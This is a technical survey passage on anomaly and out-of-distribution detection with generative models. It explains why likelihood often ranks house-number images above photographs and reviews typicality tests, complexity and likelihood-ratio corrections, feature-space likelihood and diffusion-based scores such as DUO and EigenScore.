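Some generative models compute the likelihood of an input directly, so a detector built on one of them doesn't need to combine weighted terms. If the model has learned how normal data are distributed, unfamiliar inputs should get a low probability density, and the negative log-likelihood should work as an anomaly score. Christopher Bishop proposed this for neural networks in 1994. Models didn't fit the density of photographs well enough for a serious test until the late 2010s, and they then often assigned higher density to unfamiliar inputs than to normal data.

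### House numbers under a model of photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a model called Glow on the photographs of CIFAR-10 and then computed the likelihood of house numbers from SVHN. Glow is a normalizing flow, an invertible network $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a code $f(x)$ with as many numbers as the image. Its log-likelihood is exact:

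$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term is the log-density of the code under a standard normal distribution. The second term corrects for how much the network stretches the space around $x$, as does the volume correction in Šmídl and colleagues' likelihood score.

The table gives average bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values. A lower figure means a higher likelihood.

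| Training data | Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension between new photographs and house numbers is about 3,300 bits per image. The whole distribution of house numbers lay at higher likelihoods, so outliers do not explain the gap. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with a VAE and with PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it. A Glow trained on celebrity faces also gave house numbers the higher likelihood.

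Whether likelihood flags anomalies can depend on which dataset is treated as normal. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, measured an AUROC of 0.055 for Glow with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and SVHN as the anomalies, but 0.991 with the roles swapped. Reversing the score would therefore not work for both cases, because it would lower the second AUROC to 0.009.

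Several simple remedies failed. Nalisnick and colleagues averaged the likelihoods of five separately trained models, but the gap stayed almost the same. Stopping training early would not have helped, because images of house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout training. The volume term caused the reversal in the original Glow, but a version with the same volume term for every image also failed. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

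### A Gaussian example in 3,072 dimensions

Likelihood can rate an anomaly as more normal than a typical input even when the model's density is exactly right. Suppose a normal input $x$ consists of 3,072 independent numbers, each drawn from a standard Gaussian. The natural log of its density is then $-\|x\|^2/2$ plus a constant. The squared length $\|x\|^2$ averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of 78, so nearly all samples lie close to a sphere of radius 55.4. Samples almost never fall near the origin, yet the log-density is highest there, 1,536 above its value at a typical sample.

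Now take anomalies with half the standard deviation in every dimension. Their squared length averages 768, so their log-likelihood is higher than that of the normal data by an average of

$$\frac{3072 - 768}{2} = 1152 \text{ nats}$$

The density at a typical anomaly is about $10^{500}$ times higher than at a typical normal input, a difference of about 1,150 nats. The log-likelihoods of normal inputs have a standard deviation of only 39 nats, so practically every anomaly has a higher likelihood than every normal input, and the AUROC is zero. But the probability that a normal sample lies as close to the origin as a typical anomaly is less than $10^{-424}$, because that region has so little volume.

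Images of house numbers resemble these anomalies. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the images' average pixel values are close to those of CIFAR-10, but their variance is 11% to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel. They used an approximation to show that a flow with a constant volume term should give such data a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10, whatever the flow's weights are. They also raised the likelihood of images by moving all the pixel values towards mid-grey.

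However, lower variance does not obviously explain the size of the gap. In the example with independent numbers, reducing the variance by a fifth raises the likelihood by only 0.14 bits per dimension, whereas the observed gap is 1.075. Much of the rest presumably comes from relationships between neighbouring pixels, which the example leaves out.

### Typicality

In the Gaussian example, the anomalies stand out because their likelihood is too high. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed to test whether an input has the likelihood that is usual for the model's samples. For a single input, the score is

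$$A(x) = \left|-\log p(x) - H\right|$$

where $H$ is the entropy, the average of $-\log p$ over the model's distribution. They estimated it from the training images. Inputs with a score near zero belong to the typical set, which contains nearly all of the probability. The half-width anomalies in the example lie 29 standard deviations from the normal average, so this score detects them perfectly. Somepalli and colleagues' correction for discriminator features works in the same two-sided way.

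The team tested batches of images by averaging $-\log p$ over each batch. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten, with false alarms on about 1% of normal batches. With Glow trained on ImageNet, a large and varied photo collection, it flagged only 2% of CIFAR-10 batches of two and 74% of batches of 25. Averaging over a batch makes the task easier because it reduces the normal variation. Kirichenko and colleagues object that real inputs rarely arrive in batches that are entirely normal or entirely anomalous.

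The test also fails when anomalies have about the same likelihood as normal data. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on celebrity faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 photographs peaked at nearly the same value as those of faces, and the photographs as a group were even closer to the estimated entropy than new faces were. The choice of model can matter just as much. With clothing images as the normal data and images of letters as the anomalies, the test flagged 99% of batches of two when it used a VAE, but 1% of batches of 25 when it used PixelCNN.

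Typicality reduces the whole input to one number, which can hide obvious abnormalities. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (Osada, Takahashi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the code $(\sqrt5, 0, 0, 0, 0)$, which has the typical length of a sample from a five-dimensional standard Gaussian. In 3,072 dimensions, a code with 55.4 in one place and zeros everywhere else would also pass a typicality test, although normal codes look nothing like it. The problem also occurs with adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to fool a classifier. For one type of attack on CIFAR-10 images, a typicality test on code length reached an AUROC of only 0.511. When Osada and colleagues split the codes into two parts, each part had an unusual length, but the deviations cancelled out in the total.

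Another objection is that the Gaussian example may not describe photographs. In that example, the true density is high where the anomalies lie. But if the process that produced CIFAR-10 never yields house numbers, their true density is zero, and any density the model assigns them is an estimation error. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argued in 2021 that such errors are the more plausible explanation. These errors need not noticeably worsen a model's fit to its training data, because a region can have a very high density and still contain almost no probability. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 does not generate images that look like house numbers, but this is consistent with both explanations.

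### Local dimension

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) uses local intrinsic dimension to explain why a model can assign high density to simple, unfamiliar images without generating them. Local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which the model's distribution extends around a point. It is low for simple images, so the region around them can have high density but contain very little probability.

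A model can assign a very high density to images that it will never generate in practice. Suppose it places only $10^{-100}$ of its probability around simple images, but that part of the distribution is a tenth of the usual width in 1,000 directions. The narrowing multiplies the density by $10^{1000}$, so the peak density there is still $10^{900}$ times as high as in the rest of the distribution.

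The paper's detector uses one threshold for likelihood and another for local dimension, so it can flag an input with high likelihood but low dimension. It clearly outperformed likelihood alone. One weakness is that, on image datasets, the estimator used for diffusion models gives very different dimensions than established estimators do. The paper suggests that the detector works anyway because only the ranking of the estimates matters.

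### Neighbouring pixels and the choice of prior

Kirichenko and colleagues looked inside the flows to find out what they learn. Each layer leaves some of the pixels, $x_{\text{id}}$, unchanged and uses them to transform the others:

$$y = (x_{\text{change}} + t(x_{\text{id}})) \cdot \exp(s(x_{\text{id}}))$$

A neural network computes the shift $t$ and the scale $s$. The values of $s$ add directly to the log-likelihood, so training favors large values. But a large scale also magnifies whatever remains after the shift, which lowers the density of the code. Large values therefore raise the likelihood only if $-t$ predicts the transformed pixels accurately.

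In many layers of a flow, the unchanged and transformed pixels alternate like a checkerboard, so the network can predict each pixel from its neighbours. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar in almost any image, and a flow trained on clothing predicted the pixels of handwritten digits just as well. Large patches of one colour are especially easy to predict, which would explain the high likelihood of digits, house numbers and blank images.

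Kirichenko and colleagues made the prediction network pass its information through a narrow layer, and a flow trained on clothing then gave digits a much lower likelihood than clothing. The same change helped less for a flow trained on faces, which still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces. The team also trained flows to lower the likelihood of a particular set of anomalies, which showed that flows have enough capacity to separate datasets. However, a flow trained this way to separate CIFAR-10 from celebrity faces still gave house numbers about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

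Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, attribute high likelihoods for unfamiliar inputs to the prior, the simple distribution that the codes should follow. An invertible network cannot cleanly map a one-peak prior onto data with two separate clusters, so it leaves a region of high density between them. In a two-dimensional test, a flow with a one-peak prior assigned average log-likelihoods of −3.25 to the training data and −4.87 to points between the clusters. With a two-peak prior, the log-likelihood of the points between the clusters fell to −40.11.

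A two-peak prior also lowered the likelihood of digits under models trained on trousers and sneakers. But the problem persisted when Kamoi and Kobayashi used a one-peak prior and trained each model on trousers alone or sneakers alone, so a mismatch between the classes and the prior cannot fully explain it.

### Correcting the likelihood for simple inputs

If simple images get a high likelihood from almost any model, a detector could subtract the part that is due to simplicity. In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) measured an image's complexity by its size after lossless compression. Across many datasets, this size had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with the log-likelihood under models trained on CIFAR-10. When they simplified random noise images by averaging larger and larger blocks of pixels,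 the likelihood rose at each step.

Their score is the model's negative log-likelihood minus the compressed size $L(x)$, both in bits per dimension:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

Suppose a photograph takes 3.5 bits per dimension under the model and 4.5 under the compressor, while a house number takes 2.4 and 2.6. Subtracting the compressor's figure from the model's gives the photograph a score of −1.0 and the house number −0.2, so the house number now looks more anomalous. The model compresses better than the general-purpose compressor mainly on the kind of image the model was trained on.

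The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10. PixelCNN++ is an improved version of PixelCNN.

| Test images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-colour images | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
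| TinyImageNet photographs | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The correction fixes the worst failures but helps much less with photographs that resemble the training data. Some of the apparent gain with Glow is also misleading, because Serrà and colleagues used the training images as the normal inputs. New CIFAR-10 photographs, which are not anomalies, scored 0.618 against those training images, so the 0.716 for TinyImageNet partly reflects the difference between training images and new ones.

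Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replaced the compressor with a second generative model. They trained it on the same data after randomly changing a share of the pixels, typically 10% to 20%, so that it would learn general background statistics but not the shapes of objects. The log-likelihood ratio between the two models should then cancel the background:

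$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{background}}(x)}$$

A low likelihood ratio indicates an anomaly. With clothing as the normal data and digits as the anomalies, scoring by the ratio instead of the likelihood raised the AUROC of PixelCNN++ from 0.089 to 0.994. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and SVHN as the anomalies, it rose from 0.095 to about 0.93. In a more realistic test, Ren and colleagues trained a model on DNA fragments from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tried to detect classes discovered after 2016. The AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.755, compared with 0.697 for the best classifier-based method. Ren and colleagues tuned the background model on anomalies different from those in the tests, such as images of letters or, for the DNA test, other bacteria.

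The ratio works only if the background model suits the problem. In the Gaussian example, a wider bell curve centred on the origin would not work as the background model. The log-ratio would still rise as an input gets closer to the origin, so the half-width anomalies would still look more normal than the normal data. The background model has to be relatively better than the main model at describing simple inputs.

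Later tests suggest that both corrections are unreliable. Osada and colleagues applied them to Glow with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and averaged the AUROC over eleven sets of photographs, adversarial images and noise. The complexity score averaged 0.718 and the likelihood ratio 0.411. The complexity score reached 0.789 on bedrooms but only 0.050 on towers. These results are compatible with the original ones, because the eleven sets did not include SVHN and Ren and colleagues had used PixelCNN++ instead of Glow. They show, however, that success on SVHN does not guarantee success on other data.

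### What likelihood cannot guarantee

Density depends on how one records the data. If an invertible function $g$ turns a number $x$ into $y = g(x)$, the new density is

$$p_Y(y) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|g'(x)|}$$

For a standard bell curve, the density is 0.399 at 0 and 0.0044 at 3, so 3 looks like the anomaly. Recording the same data on a scale that stretches the region around 0 a hundredfold and leaves the region around 3 unchanged lowers the density at 0 to 0.0040, so 0 now looks like the anomaly. The effect grows with the number of dimensions. Stretching each of 3,072 dimensions by 1% lowers the density by a factor of about $2 \times 10^{13}$.

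Le Lan and Dinh used this fact to argue that even a perfect density model cannot guarantee anomaly detection. Their argument rules out treating low density as the mark of an anomaly in every coordinate system, and it also affects Ruff and colleagues' definition of an anomaly as an input with very low density. Likelihood may still work well in suitable coordinates. The ratio of two densities stays the same in any coordinates, because changing coordinates divides both densities by the same factor.

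The choice of coordinates cannot fully explain the failure on house numbers either. The PixelCNN that Nalisnick and colleagues trained also failed, even though it outputs probabilities for discrete pixel values instead of densities, and relabelling those values one for one leaves the probabilities unchanged.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues made a separate argument that no detector works against every possible kind of anomaly. For any score, the anomalies could come from the half of the normal distribution with the lowest scores. A random anomaly would then score higher than a random normal input only a quarter of the time, giving an AUROC of 0.25. Every detector therefore needs some assumption about what the anomalies are like. But each anomaly in this construction is also a possible normal input, so hardly anyone would call it strange, and the argument does not show that detecting house numbers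 among photographs is impossible.

Using likelihood as an anomaly score amounts to assuming that anomalies are uniformly distributed. The best way to distinguish normal data with density $p$ from anomalies with a known density $q$ is to rank inputs by $p(x)/q(x)$. If $q$ is constant, the ranking depends only on $p$, so likelihood is the optimal detector, as *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows. In pixel space, uniformly distributed anomalies look like random noise, which plain likelihood detected perfectly in Serrà and colleagues' tests. Images of house numbers look nothing like noise, so the optimality result does not cover them. Changing the coordinates changes which anomalies count as uniform, so choosing coordinates means making an assumption about the anomalies.

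Maximum-likelihood training does not guarantee that a model will assign low likelihood to unfamiliar inputs. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and any finite training set, another density has the same values on all the training points and arbitrarily high values on any finite set of other points. The second density matches the first in tiny balls around the training points, which contain little probability, and concentrates the rest in small regions around the other points. Both densities score equally well on the training objective. Which of the possible densities a real network learns depends on its architecture and training procedure.

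### Likelihood on learned features

A generative model can also be trained on the features that a pretrained network extracts from an image, instead of on the pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues did this for a flow with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and SVHN as the anomalies, and features from a classifier trained on ImageNet raised the AUROC from 0.060 to 0.733. The features still had 1,792 dimensions, so high dimensionality alone does not explain the failure on pixels.

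Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a larger scale in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, training a diffusion model on the features of ImageNet images. The model defines a smooth path from each feature vector to random noise. The vector's log-likelihood is the log-density of the path's end point plus a correction for how the path stretches or squeezes the surrounding space, as in a flow.

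The table compares this likelihood with two other scores that need no labels for the normal data. One is the distance to the nearest training features, and the other is how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions of variation, much like a PCA reconstruction error. The figures are AUROCs in percent, averaged over four sets of OOD images.

| Feature network | Training of the network | Likelihood | Nearest neighbours | Residual |
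|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | With labels | 95.18 | 92.51 | 92.71 |
| DINOv2 | Without labels | 93.16 | 93.10 | 92.19 |
| Swin | With labels | 91.58 | 92.16 | 92.81 |
| DINO | Without labels | 87.18 | 87.31 | 90.02 |
| ResNet50d | With labels | 83.22 | 89.70 | 86.72 |
| MAE | Without labels | 63.76 | 66.56 | 65.48 |

Likelihood ranked first with ViT and, by a negligible margin, with DINOv2, but last with the other four feature networks. The choice of network mattered far more than the choice of score. With MAE features, likelihood scored 41.44 on photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, so the reversal can occur in feature space too.

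When the team also gave the diffusion model class information, its average with ViT features rose to 96.35, just above the best rival method's 96.23. With DINOv2 features, diffusion models that fitted the normal data more accurately also detected anomalies better. Ding and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues sometimes found the opposite for earlier generative models.

The results support the view that likelihood can work in suitable coordinates, but they do not show that a model trained only on normal data can learn those coordinates. The feature networks were trained on large image collections, some much broader than the normal data. The effect of this training is especially clear in a test that treated healthy tissue as normal and tumours as anomalous. Likelihood reached 89.38 with features from a network trained on tissue images, but only 61.29 with features from DINO, which was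 trained on ordinary photographs.

A feature network changes the coordinates and, like GANomaly's first encoder, also discards information, so an anomaly can leave the features unchanged and escape detection.

### Reconstruction error with a typicality penalty

Osada and colleagues combined typicality with reconstruction error in a normalizing flow. In theory a flow's inverse returns every input exactly, but the computer rounds its calculations, and the inverse can magnify the rounding errors into a reconstruction error. Osada and colleagues expect this to happen most for inputs away from the normal data, where the density changes abruptly or the latent code is extremely improbable.

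To increase the error for untypical inputs, they shift the code before inverting it. With $z = f(x)$ and $d$ dimensions, the score is

$$A(x) = \left\|x - f^{-1}\!\left(z + \lambda\,\xi(z)\,\frac{z}{\|z\|}\right)\right\|, \qquad \xi(z) = -\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\|z\| - \sqrt d\right)\left(\frac{\|z\| - \sqrt d}{\sqrt d}\right)^{\!2}$$

The shift moves the code towards the sphere of typical codes and grows with the square of the code's distance from it. For TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the sphere's radius $\sqrt d$ is 110.9, and Osada and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 100. Celebrity faces had a median code length of 116.8, which gives a shift of 0.29. A code one unit away from the sphere moves by 0.008.

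The table gives AUROCs in percent with TinyImageNet as the normal data. PGD and CW are two methods for making adversarial images.

| Anomalies | Typicality of the code length | Reconstruction error | Error with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | 97.5 | 46.7 | 95.6 |
| Bedrooms | 98.8 | 62.0 | 99.0 |
| Towers | 98.7 | 59.5 | 97.4 |
| Adversarial images, weak PGD attack | 83.5 | 92.9 | 95.0 |
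| Adversarial images, weaker CW attack | 51.9 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| Average over ten sets | 88.7 | 79.9 | 97.4 |

Typicality detected the unfamiliar photographs well but missed the CW images, while reconstruction error did the opposite. The combined score kept most of the strengths of both. The latent term clearly helped here because it misses different anomalies from the reconstruction error.

The penalty helped much less where the reconstruction error already worked. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, it raised the average from 94.9 to 96.3, and with full-size ImageNet photographs no result improved by more than 0.8 points. Osada and colleagues chose $\lambda$ empirically, using 50 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for the other two collections, so a user without known anomalies would need another way to set it. The score also depends on rounding errors, so a threshold set on one computer may not work on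 another that uses a different numerical precision.

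## Combined scores in diffusion models

At the core of a diffusion model is a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images. Training adds random noise of varying strength to normal images and adjusts the network to return the clean originals with the smallest possible squared error. The finished model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. A detector can instead take an existing image $x$, add noise to it and measure how well the denoiser $D$ recovers it:

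$$s_R(x) = \mathbb{E}\,\|x - D(x + \sigma\epsilon)\|^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise, $\sigma$ is the noise level, and the average is over random draws of the noise. A little noise hides only fine detail, and the denoiser can copy the rest from its input. Heavy noise hides almost everything, so the denoiser has to fill in the image from what it learned about normal data. The noise level therefore has the same role as the width of the code in an autoencoder, but the user can change it without retraining. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes noise levels as degrees of an information bottleneck. Its detector is for reinforcement-learning systems that have to learn from a fixed set of recordings without trying anything out, and it flags actions unlike those in the recordings. It denoises only once, so each score takes a single pass through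 the network.

In the line example, the autoencoder reproduced point A exactly, but a denoiser can give A a large error if the noise level is high enough. The denoiser with the smallest average error pulls every point towards the centre of the data, and pulls harder as the noise grows. At a noise level of 0.1, it moves A from 8 to 7.92 on average, a shift smaller than the error left by the noise. At a noise level of 1, it moves A to 4 on average, a far larger error than normal points have. A real network may behave differently, since it was trained on hardly any noisy points that far out.

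### Why anomalies can have smaller errors

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, worked out when this score ranks anomalies as more normal than the normal data. Let $D_p$ be the best possible denoiser for normal data and $D_q$ the best possible one for the anomalies. Let $\mathrm{err}_q(D_p)$ be the average squared error of $D_p$ on anomalies, and so on, and let $y$ be a noisy anomaly. Then

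$$\mathrm{err}_q(D_p) - \mathrm{err}_p(D_p) = \big[\mathrm{err}_q(D_q) - \mathrm{err}_p(D_p)\big] + \mathbb{E}_q\|D_p(y) - D_q(y)\|^2$$

The left side is the gap the detector relies on. The expression in square brackets compares how hard normal and anomalous inputs are to denoise when each has its own ideal denoiser. The last term, the mismatch, measures how much the normal denoiser's outputs differ from the ideal outputs for anomalies.

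This follows from writing the error on an anomaly as $x - D_p(y) = (x - D_q(y)) + (D_q(y) - D_p(y))$ and squaring it. $D_q(y)$ is the average of all the clean anomalies that could have produced $y$, so the first bracket averages to zero for any given $y$, and so does the cross term. Subtracting $\mathrm{err}_p(D_p)$ from both sides gives the result.

The mismatch cannot be negative, but the difference in difficulty is negative when anomalies are easier to denoise than normal inputs. If it is negative enough to outweigh the mismatch, anomalies have smaller errors than normal inputs on average, and the score inverts.

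The half-width anomalies that the likelihood failed to detect also go undetected here. Suppose normal inputs have variance 1 in each dimension, the anomalies have variance 0.25 and the noise has variance 1. $D_p$ multiplies every noisy value by 0.5, while $D_q$ multiplies it by 0.2. The average squared error per dimension is 0.5 for normal inputs under $D_p$ and 0.2 for anomalies under $D_q$, a difference in difficulty of −0.3. The mismatch adds only 0.1125, so the normal denoiser's error on the anomalies is 0.3125, well below the 0.5 for normal inputs. In an input with thousands of such dimensions, this gap would give almost every anomaly a lower error than almost every normal input.

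Javid and colleagues measured both parts with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs as the normal data and SVHN house numbers as the anomalies. This required a second denoiser trained on house numbers, which a detector in use would not have. House numbers were much easier to denoise than photographs, and the mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of that difference. Reconstruction error alone had an AUROC of 0.148 with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and 0.122 with CIFAR-100.

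Other ways of measuring the reconstruction can work on these pairs. DDPM-OOD, a 2023 detector that measures the perceptual quality of reconstructions, reached 0.944 and 0.870 in the same study. But it had its own inversion, scoring 0.208 when the normal data were ImageNet photographs and the anomalies were house numbers.

### Sensitivity as a second term

DUO's second term measures sensitivity, or how much the denoiser's internal features change when the noisy input changes slightly. This can help when reconstruction error fails to flag an anomaly. Suppose each input is a single number, normal inputs are −1 or 1 with equal probability, and an anomaly is 0. Given a noisy value $y$, the best denoiser returns the average of −1 and 1 weighted by their probabilities given $y$, which is $\tanh(y/\sigma^2)$.

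Near $y = 0$ the two normal values are about equally probable, so the denoiser returns a number close to 0. Their probabilities also change fastest with $y$ there. The posterior variance, which is the variance of the clean value given $y$, measures how uncertain the clean value is, and the slope of the denoiser equals this variance divided by $\sigma^2$. The table gives averages over the noise, with the posterior variance calculated as if every input were normal.

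| Noise level | Squared error, normal | Squared error, anomaly | Posterior variance, normal | Posterior variance, anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

At the higher noise level the anomaly has the smaller error, but its posterior variance is larger at both levels. Javid and colleagues prove a version of this for many dimensions, in which normal data lie on two parallel sheets and anomalies lie midway between them. When the noise is large compared with the distance between the sheets, anomalies have a smaller error than normal data, but their total posterior variance is higher on average at every noise level.

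Sensitivity works well in this case because the anomalies lie exactly where the denoiser's output is uncertain. An anomaly at 5 would have almost no sensitivity, since the denoiser would return 1 with near certainty, but its squared error would be about 16. This is an argument for using both scores, since the error catches the anomaly at 5 and sensitivity catches the one at 0.

The proof concerns the denoiser's output, but DUO measures the response at an inner layer because later layers can weaken or cancel it. When the anomalies were images of house numbers, several inner layers responded more strongly to them than to normal photographs, while the response at the output was about the same or weaker. The theory cannot establish what a given layer of a trained network computes, so the evidence for using inner layers comes from such experiments.

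To compute the sensitivity, DUO adds noise to the image and picks 32 random directions $v_j$ of length 1. It then nudges the noisy image $y$ a small distance $\delta = 0.1$ forwards and backwards along each direction and records the change in the layer's activations $f$:

$$r_j = \frac{f(y + \delta v_j) - f(y - \delta v_j)}{2\delta}$$

The 32 responses form the rows of a matrix $R$. The sensitivity is the sum of the three largest eigenvalues of $RR^T$, which measures the strength of the response in its three dominant directions. When Javid and colleagues summed all 32 eigenvalues instead, the average AUROC of the full detector fell from 0.897 to 0.862.

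### Standardising and adding the terms

DUO computes both terms at several noise levels for 500 normal images that are not in the test set. It standardises each term at each level, combines the levels and standardises again, which gives $z_R$ for reconstruction error and $z_J$ for sensitivity. The anomaly score is

$$S_\gamma(x) = \gamma\,z_R(x) + (1 - \gamma)\,z_J(x)$$

with a weight $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

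Javid and colleagues analyse the sum by how far it separates the two groups' averages, in standard deviations of the normal data. Let $\Delta_R$ and $\Delta_J$ be the amounts by which anomalies exceed normal inputs on each standardised term, and let $\rho$ be the correlation of the terms on normal inputs. The average of the sum is then higher for anomalies by $m$, and its variance on normal inputs is $v$:

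$$m = \gamma\,\Delta_R + (1-\gamma)\,\Delta_J \qquad\qquad v = 1 - 2\gamma(1-\gamma)(1-\rho)$$

The separation is $m/\sqrt{v}$.

With the best possible weights, its square is

$$\Delta_J^2 + \frac{(\Delta_R - \rho\,\Delta_J)^2}{1 - \rho^2}$$

The second part is the gain over sensitivity alone, which is zero only if $\Delta_R = \rho\,\Delta_J$, when the error shifts by exactly the amount expected from its correlation with sensitivity. The gain is therefore largest when the error and sensitivity both respond to anomalies but vary differently on normal inputs.

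The best weight for the reconstruction error can be negative, which DUO does not allow. But a positive weight can help even when anomalies lower the error, if error and sensitivity are negatively correlated, because their random variations on normal inputs partly cancel. On CIFAR-100 the correlation was −0.367. At that correlation, if anomalies raised sensitivity by 2 standard deviations, some positive weight on the error would help as long as they lowered the error by less than 0.73 standard deviations.

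The formula uses only averages and the spread of the normal data, but it described the real scores fairly well. Across 14 dataset pairs, its predicted AUROC differed from the measured AUROC by about 0.037 on average.

When both terms deserve a positive weight, the best $\gamma$ is

$$\gamma^* = \frac{\Delta_R - \rho\,\Delta_J}{(1-\rho)(\Delta_R + \Delta_J)}$$

The user can estimate the correlation $\rho$ from normal images but does not know the two shifts. DUO estimates them by treating rotated and upside-down copies of the normal images as anomalies. On CIFAR-10, these copies raised the error by 0.439 standard deviations and the sensitivity by 2.629, and $\rho$ was −0.096, which gives a weight of $\gamma = 0.206$. The weight was 0.318 for CIFAR-100, 0.438 for house numbers and 0.507 for CelebA.

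### DUO on twelve dataset pairs

Javid and colleagues used four image collections, treating each in turn as normal data and the other three as anomalies. Each test had 500 normal and 500 anomalous images. The table gives AUROCs.

| Normal data | Anomalies | Reconstruction error | Sensitivity | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.996 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| Faces | CIFAR-100 | 0.993 | 0.978 | 1.000 |
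| Faces | House numbers | 0.558 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.601 | 0.861 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.148 | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.827 | 0.800 | 0.872 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.524 | 0.633 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100 | Faces | 0.697 | 0.501 | 0.544 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.122 | 0.899 | 0.839 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.993 | 0.861 | 0.995 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-100 | 0.994 | 0.866 | 0.994 |
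| House numbers | Faces | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.996 |
| Average | | 0.704 | 0.856 | 0.897 |

The sum beat both of its terms on seven pairs, matched the better term on one and scored below the better term on four. Its main benefit is that it protects against choosing the wrong term. It relies mainly on sensitivity when house numbers are the anomalies and on reconstruction error when they are the normal data. Using only the better term for each pair would average 0.907, slightly more than the sum, but this requires knowing the anomalies in advance.

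For CIFAR-100, no single weight $\gamma$ suits both house numbers and faces as anomalies. The fixed weight of 0.318 is too high for house numbers, where the inverted error lowers the AUROC from 0.899 to 0.839. It is too low for faces, where the AUROC is 0.544 but would have been 0.614 with equal weights and 0.697 with the error alone.

Among the 12 rival detectors in the study, the best average was 0.838, for the method that Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, had introduced a year earlier. DUO's average is about 6 points higher. At least one rival did better than DUO on four of the twelve pairs:

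- EigenScore reached 0.880 for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 as the normal data, a lead of 0.004 that is well within the sampling error of the test.
- GEPC, a detector based on rotations and flips, reached 0.935 for faces against CIFAR-10.
- DiffPath, which measures the path an image takes as a diffusion model turns it into noise, reached 0.887 for faces against CIFAR-100.
- DDPM-OOD reached 0.870 for house numbers against CIFAR-100.

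On other collections, DUO again had a high average, but a rival did better on some pairs. With CIFAR photographs as the normal data, DiffPath scored 0.993 and 0.995 at detecting TinyImageNet photographs, while DUO scored 0.952 and 0.855. EigenScore led on two collections of scenes. DUO's clearest lead was on larger images of 256 by 256 pixels. With portraits as the normal data, it scored 0.999 on both animal faces and microscope images, where the best rival averaged 0.826.

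### EigenScore and the output of the denoiser

EigenScore uses a measure of sensitivity too, but takes it at the denoiser's output and does not add reconstruction error. For an ideal denoiser, the posterior covariance of the clean image $x$ given the noisy image $y$ is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x \mid y) = \sigma^2\,\frac{\partial D(y)}{\partial y}$$

This matrix describes how the possible clean images differ. Its largest eigenvalues measure the uncertainty in the directions where the images differ most. Shoushtari, who also worked on DUO, and colleagues estimate the top three eigenvalues by repeatedly nudging the input and passing it through the denoiser. They add the three eigenvalues, standardise the total at each noise level and sum the standardised values over the levels.

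Part of their argument for the method does not hold, because a denoiser trained on normal data need not have larger errors on anomalies than on normal inputs. They infer that it must from an inequality that compares two denoisers on the same anomalies, but this inequality shows only that the mismatch cannot be negative. It omits the difference in difficulty between anomalies and normal inputs, which causes the inversion. Their results still favour the eigenvalues, which averaged an AUROC of 0.834 on the twelve pairs, compared with 0.652 for the squared error at the same noise levels.

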